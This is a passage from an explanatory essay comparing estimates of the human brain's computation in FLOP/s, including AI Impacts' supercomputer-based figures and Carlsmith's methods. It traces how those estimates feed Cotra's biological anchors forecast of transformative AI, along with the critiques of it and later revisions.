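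Using HPCG scores in the conversion lowers Fugaku's ratio from 2,100 FLOP/s per TEPS to about 75, which lowers the estimate for the brain to between 1e15 and 5e16 FLOP/s. Frontier's ratio falls from 44,000 to about 460.

The better benchmark depends on how a computer would do the brain's work. A simulation that fetches a synapse's weight each time a spike arrives and uses it only once resembles HPCG. An artificial neural network that processes many inputs together can use each weight many times per fetch, which is closer to Linpack. The question of how many FLOP/s would be enough applies to both kinds of system, and we can't tell which ratio to use by counting the brain's spikes.

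### The overlap with the mechanistic method

Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s also starts from the number of spikes through synapses per second. He multiplies that number by 1 to 100 FLOPs, his allowance for modelling what each spike does at a synapse. AI Impacts multiplies the same number by about 530. If the brain has half as many synapses as people think, or its neurons fire twice as often, both estimates change by the same factor.

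The overlap between the two ranges, from about 1e16 to 1e17, is therefore weak confirmation of either. Only the multipliers are independent evidence, and they disagree, since AI Impacts' 530 is five times the top of Carlsmith's range. Carlsmith's multiplier estimates the arithmetic needed to reproduce a spike's effects, while AI Impacts' is the arithmetic that supercomputer designers supplied alongside a given ability to search graphs. AI Impacts hoped to provide a relatively independent check on other estimates. Its estimate is more independent of Moravec's, which was based on the computing capacity of the retina.

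### Why the V100 gives a lower figure

Christiano counts each spike once, while TEPS counts it at every synapse it reaches, which is 1,800 to 3,200 times with AI Impacts' synapse count. Neither Christiano nor AI Impacts applies the synapse count to the V100. Reading a one-byte weight for each of 1e14 traversals a second would take 100 V100s, which together have 1e16 FLOP/s. This estimate of 1e16 FLOP/s is at the bottom of AI Impacts' range and is 1,000 times the V100-based estimate of 1e13 FLOP/s that counts each spike once.

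At 530 FLOP/s per TEPS, 1e14 traversals a second imply about 5e16 FLOP/s, which is 5,000 times the V100 estimate. The way of counting accounts for a factor of 1,000, and the choice of reference machine accounts for the remaining factor of five. The factor of five is partly a coincidence, because the V100's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. In the 64-bit arithmetic that Linpack uses, 100 V100s have only about 8e14 FLOP/s, so the two kinds of machine differ by a factor of about 60.

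Message traffic among the chips falls between the two counts. A chip has to send each spike it produces at most once to each of the other 99 chips, however many synapses the spike reaches, because the receiving chips can pass it on to their own neurons. At 1e11 spikes a second, the chips would exchange at most about 1e13 messages a second, which is 100 times Christiano's count and a tenth of the number of traversals.

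## The results beside the other methods, and their use in AI timelines

Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain. The two communication estimates fall on either side of that figure. The table below lists them with the results of his other three methods.

| Method | FLOP/s | Weight Carlsmith gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 1e13 to 1e17 | The most. He finds the range plausible, and thinks the arguments for going lower are stronger than those for going higher |
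| Functional | 1e12 to 1e20, depending on the model | Less. Some of it is weak evidence that the mechanistic range isn't much too low |
| Limit | 1e19 to 7e21 | He doubts that the requirement exceeds this ceiling, but doesn't think the method is airtight |
| Communication (V100) | 1e14 or less | Little. He has not vetted it |
| Communication (supercomputers) | 1e16 to 3e17 | Little. He has not vetted it |

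### How the other methods work

The mechanistic range comes from 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second, at 1 to 100 FLOPs each. Unlike the communication method, this approach requires a view of what a synapse does with a spike, and the estimate fails if a process that Carlsmith leaves out needs most of the computation. He looks at several candidates and thinks none would add much. Neuropeptides, for example, are chemical signals that spread slowly to whole groups of cells, and a neuron may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, so even if each needed as many FLOP/s as a neuron, the total would only roughly double.

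Nobody can check these judgements against a working model of a brain. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but as of 2020 no simulated worm behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience techniques to a simulated microprocessor. Although they could observe and change anything in it, the techniques did not give a meaningful account of how it processes information. Experts therefore rely on defaults. Some assume a simple model is enough until proven otherwise, while others start from the brain's full biophysical complexity. In an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation, the consensus was for a level of detail that would need between 1e18 and 1e25 FLOP/s.

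The functional method assumes that an artificial system does the same job as some part of the brain, and that the rest of the brain needs about as much computation for its size. Moravec estimated that a computer could do the retina's work with 1e9 calculations a second, and multiplied by 100,000 to get 1e14 for the whole brain. Recent neural-network models of retinal cells need far more computation, which leads to much higher totals. Other estimates start from the visual cortex. Carlsmith trusts all of these less, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody knows everything the visual cortex does.

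The limit method uses Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit. At body temperature this is about 3e-21 joules, so a brain that uses 20 watts can erase at most 7e21 bits a second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the ceiling is 7e21 FLOP/s. If a FLOP erases 700 bits, which is plausible because each FLOP consists of many simpler logical steps, the ceiling drops to about 1e19 FLOP/s. This method doesn't require comparing the brain with a human-built machine, but it can't show how far below the ceiling the brain operates. Carlsmith's endnotes cite an estimate that synapses and cells use 1e5 to 1e8 times the thermodynamic minimum. Dividing 7e21 by those factors gives 7e13 to 7e16 bits a second, which is close to the mechanistic range, though that range is in FLOP/s.

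Carlsmith sees a less than 10% chance that matching the brain takes more than 1e21 FLOP/s. He relies partly on arguments related to the limit method, and partly on the lower figures from the other methods. His figure of 1e15 is also roughly his median for running the kind of brain model that best fits the mechanistic evidence. He warns that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

The supercomputer estimate does not contradict him, since neither figure is meant as a minimum. Even the upper end of that estimate is less than 1/3,000 of 1e21.

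### From the brain to a training run

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) uses an estimate of the brain's computational power to forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimates how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods. Then she projects how quickly better algorithms, cheaper hardware and bigger budgets will make the training affordable.

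Her central figure for the brain is 1e15 FLOP/s. In an interview with Filan (2021), she explained that it allows 1 to 10 operations each time a synapse fires, which happens about once a second, and assumes that processing inside neurons doesn't dominate the total. The brain has about 1,000 times fewer neurons than synapses, so this processing would dominate only if it took more than 1,000 times as much computation in each neuron as in each synapse. This is the mechanistic method, and it uses neither communication estimate. Those estimates could have influenced her figure only through Carlsmith's overall judgement, in which they counted for little.

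Cotra then adjusted for the differences between brains and AI systems. A transformative model wouldn't need all of a brain's abilities, which she thought might reduce the computation required by a factor of ten. But human designs tend to be worse than evolution's. Eyes capture more detail than cameras, and they are smaller and take fewer resources to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves but cost far more to manufacture. She allowed a factor of about 100 for this. Together, the two adjustments put her median for the model at 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, ten times the brain figure. A subjective second is the time in which a model processes as much data as a person does in one second.

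To get from running the model to training it, she uses this formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the model's FLOP per subjective second, and P is its number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Training needs K × P^α separate pieces of feedback, where K is a constant and α is about 0.8. H is the effective horizon, the amount of experience the model needs to get one piece of feedback. It may be about a second for predicting the next word in a text, but could be a year for learning to carry out a year-long plan. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty, and considers values from one second to several years plausible.

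Cotra splits the possible horizons into short, medium and long, which gives three "neural network" anchors. Three other anchors come more directly from biology. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does while growing up, and the evolution anchor is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. The genome anchor is like the long-horizon one, but with only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. She gives the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and leaves 10% for the possibility that all of them are too low.

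### The lifetime anchor at three brain figures

Cotra assumes a person takes about 1e9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity. Multiplying this time by the brain's FLOP/s gives the computation in one lifetime.

The size of the largest training runs in 2026 has to be extrapolated. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives about 1e23 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, and a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year for training computation. Six years at that rate gives 2e26 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives about 2.5e24 FLOP for Google's PaLM in 2022, and four years of growth at the same rate gives 4e26 FLOP.

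| Brain FLOP/s | FLOP in one lifetime | Training run of similar size | Cotra's median (1,000 times larger) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 1e23 | GPT-3 | 1e26 |
| 1e15 | 1e24 | PaLM, to within a factor of three | 1e27 |
| 3e17 | 3e26 | The largest of 2026 | 3e29 |

Even with the highest communication estimate, the largest training runs now use about as much computation as a human brain does in 32 years. If the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s, they use a few hundred times as much as it does in that time.

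Cotra's median for this anchor was about 1,000 times a single lifetime's worth of computation, partly because AI systems learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3's training text would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and DeepMind's AlphaStar played the video game StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. Another reason is that babies may start with knowledge that evolution built in. She still gave this anchor a weight of only 5%, arguing that companies would already have trained a transformative model if training one were so cheap. Ruling out amounts that companies could already afford raised her median from 1e27 to 1e28.

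Training PaLM took more computation than a brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform in a lifetime, and it did not produce transformative AI. This is weak evidence about whether 1e15 FLOP/s is right for the brain, because a training method that learns less from each example than a child does would need more computation whatever the brain's computational power is.

### The neural-network anchors

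The lifetime anchor changes in proportion to the brain figure. The neural-network anchors change almost with its square, because Cotra assumes that a model with more FLOP/s also has more parameters, which need more training data. With α at 0.8, training FLOP is proportional to the brain figure to the power 1.8. Cotra rounds this to a factor of about 100 in training FLOP for a tenfold change in the model's FLOP/s.

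The middle column below shows her medians. In the columns on either side, the neural-network anchors scale with the 1.8 power, and the genome anchor scales proportionally because its parameter count is fixed.

| Anchor | Weight | Brain at 1e14 | Brain at 1e15 | Brain at 3e17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 20% | 2e29 | 1e31 | 3e35 |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 5e32 | 3e34 | 9e38 |
| Long horizon | 15% | 2e36 | 1e38 | 3e42 |
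| Genome | 10% | 3e32 | 3e33 | 9e35 |

Going from the V100 estimate to the top of the supercomputer range multiplies the brain figure by 3,000 and the neural-network anchors by nearly 2 million. Both increases are smaller than the uncertainty about the horizon, which spans a factor of a billion.

With a brain estimate of 3e17 FLOP/s, the long-horizon anchor exceeds the evolution anchor, which Cotra puts at 1e41 FLOP. She bases the evolution anchor on nematodes, at about 10,000 FLOP/s each, rather than on the human brain. A nematode has about 7,500 synapses, so she is again allowing roughly one FLOP per synapse per second. The evolution anchor would rise too if the brain estimate rose because each synapse needed more computation, but not if it rose because people have more synapses than Carlsmith thought.

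Epoch AI's summary of the forecast gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, criticized the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any cognitive task a person can.) According to Astral Codex Ten, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new paradigm to make the calculation irrelevant. People couldn't build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920, and a steady trend in efficiency doesn't describe that kind of change. If the computation needed for AI depends on a method nobody has found yet, knowing the brain's FLOP/s does little to help predict when AI will arrive.

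Yudkowsky offered a rough biological comparison of his own. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, an earlier review of the dispute, he thought Moravec was wrong to ignore training, and that the right anchor for training lies between evolution and a human childhood. He expected new paradigms to move AI towards the childhood end. In Cotra's figures, that range runs from 1e24 to 1e41 FLOP, which is too wide to predict when advanced AI will arrive.

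Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy argues in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targets assumptions Cotra's report explicitly does not make. Cotra doesn't claim that developers will build transformative AI by training one giant model, and she doesn't base her timelines only on when such a training run becomes affordable. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the specific weaknesses people have pointed out to him but still finds the framework useful for setting bounds.

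Cotra's probabilities are consistent with using 2050 as a late bound. She thinks there is about an 80% chance that the long-horizon amount of computation or less would be enough, even with 2020 algorithms. A better paradigm would only bring the date forward, so Yudkowsky's argument counts against treating 2050 as a best guess but not against treating it as a late bound.

### How the forecast has fared

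By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson extended her framework in a report for Open Philanthropy on how quickly AI might advance as it nears human level. He added the effect of AI speeding up AI research, which, according to Astral Codex Ten, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. The blog now describes most AGI estimates as falling between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

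The largest error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on one study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. For transformative AI, she assumed a slower halving, every two to three years. She said at the time she had spent less effort on this than on any other main part of the model. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. Using data from Epoch AI, John Crox calculated in 2025 that algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year, where Cotra and Davidson had expected about 1.3 times. Together with growth in hardware and spending, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the new figures, Davidson's model gives 2030.

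According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky's objection was partly right. Progress has come mostly from more computation, as Cotra expected, and no new paradigm has overturned the calculation. But Yudkowsky had argued that AI would arrive before 2050 either way, because people would find another method first if deep learning was going to take that long. In the blog's view, he was broadly right about the date, though the rapid progress so far has come from deep learning.

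Astral Codex Ten also argues that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours without being transformative. This confuses the length of the tasks a trained model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback in training. Some researchers told her that learning to predict what comes next might account for most of the computation used in training, and that the resulting skills might carry over to longer tasks. If models trained mostly that way can work for hours, that is evidence for a short horizon.

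The brain estimate affects the forecast date less when effective computation grows faster. If effective computation grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3's 1e23 FLOP in 2020, it would reach the medium-horizon anchor of 3e34 FLOP in about 21 years. At 10.7-fold a year, it would take about 11 years, until 2031. Raising the brain estimate from 1e15 to 3e17 FLOP/s would delay the date by eight years at the slower rate but only four at the faster one. Lowering it to 1e14 would bring the date forward by about three years at the slower rate and two at the faster one. The mistake about growth moved the date slightly more than a 300-fold mistake about the brain would have.
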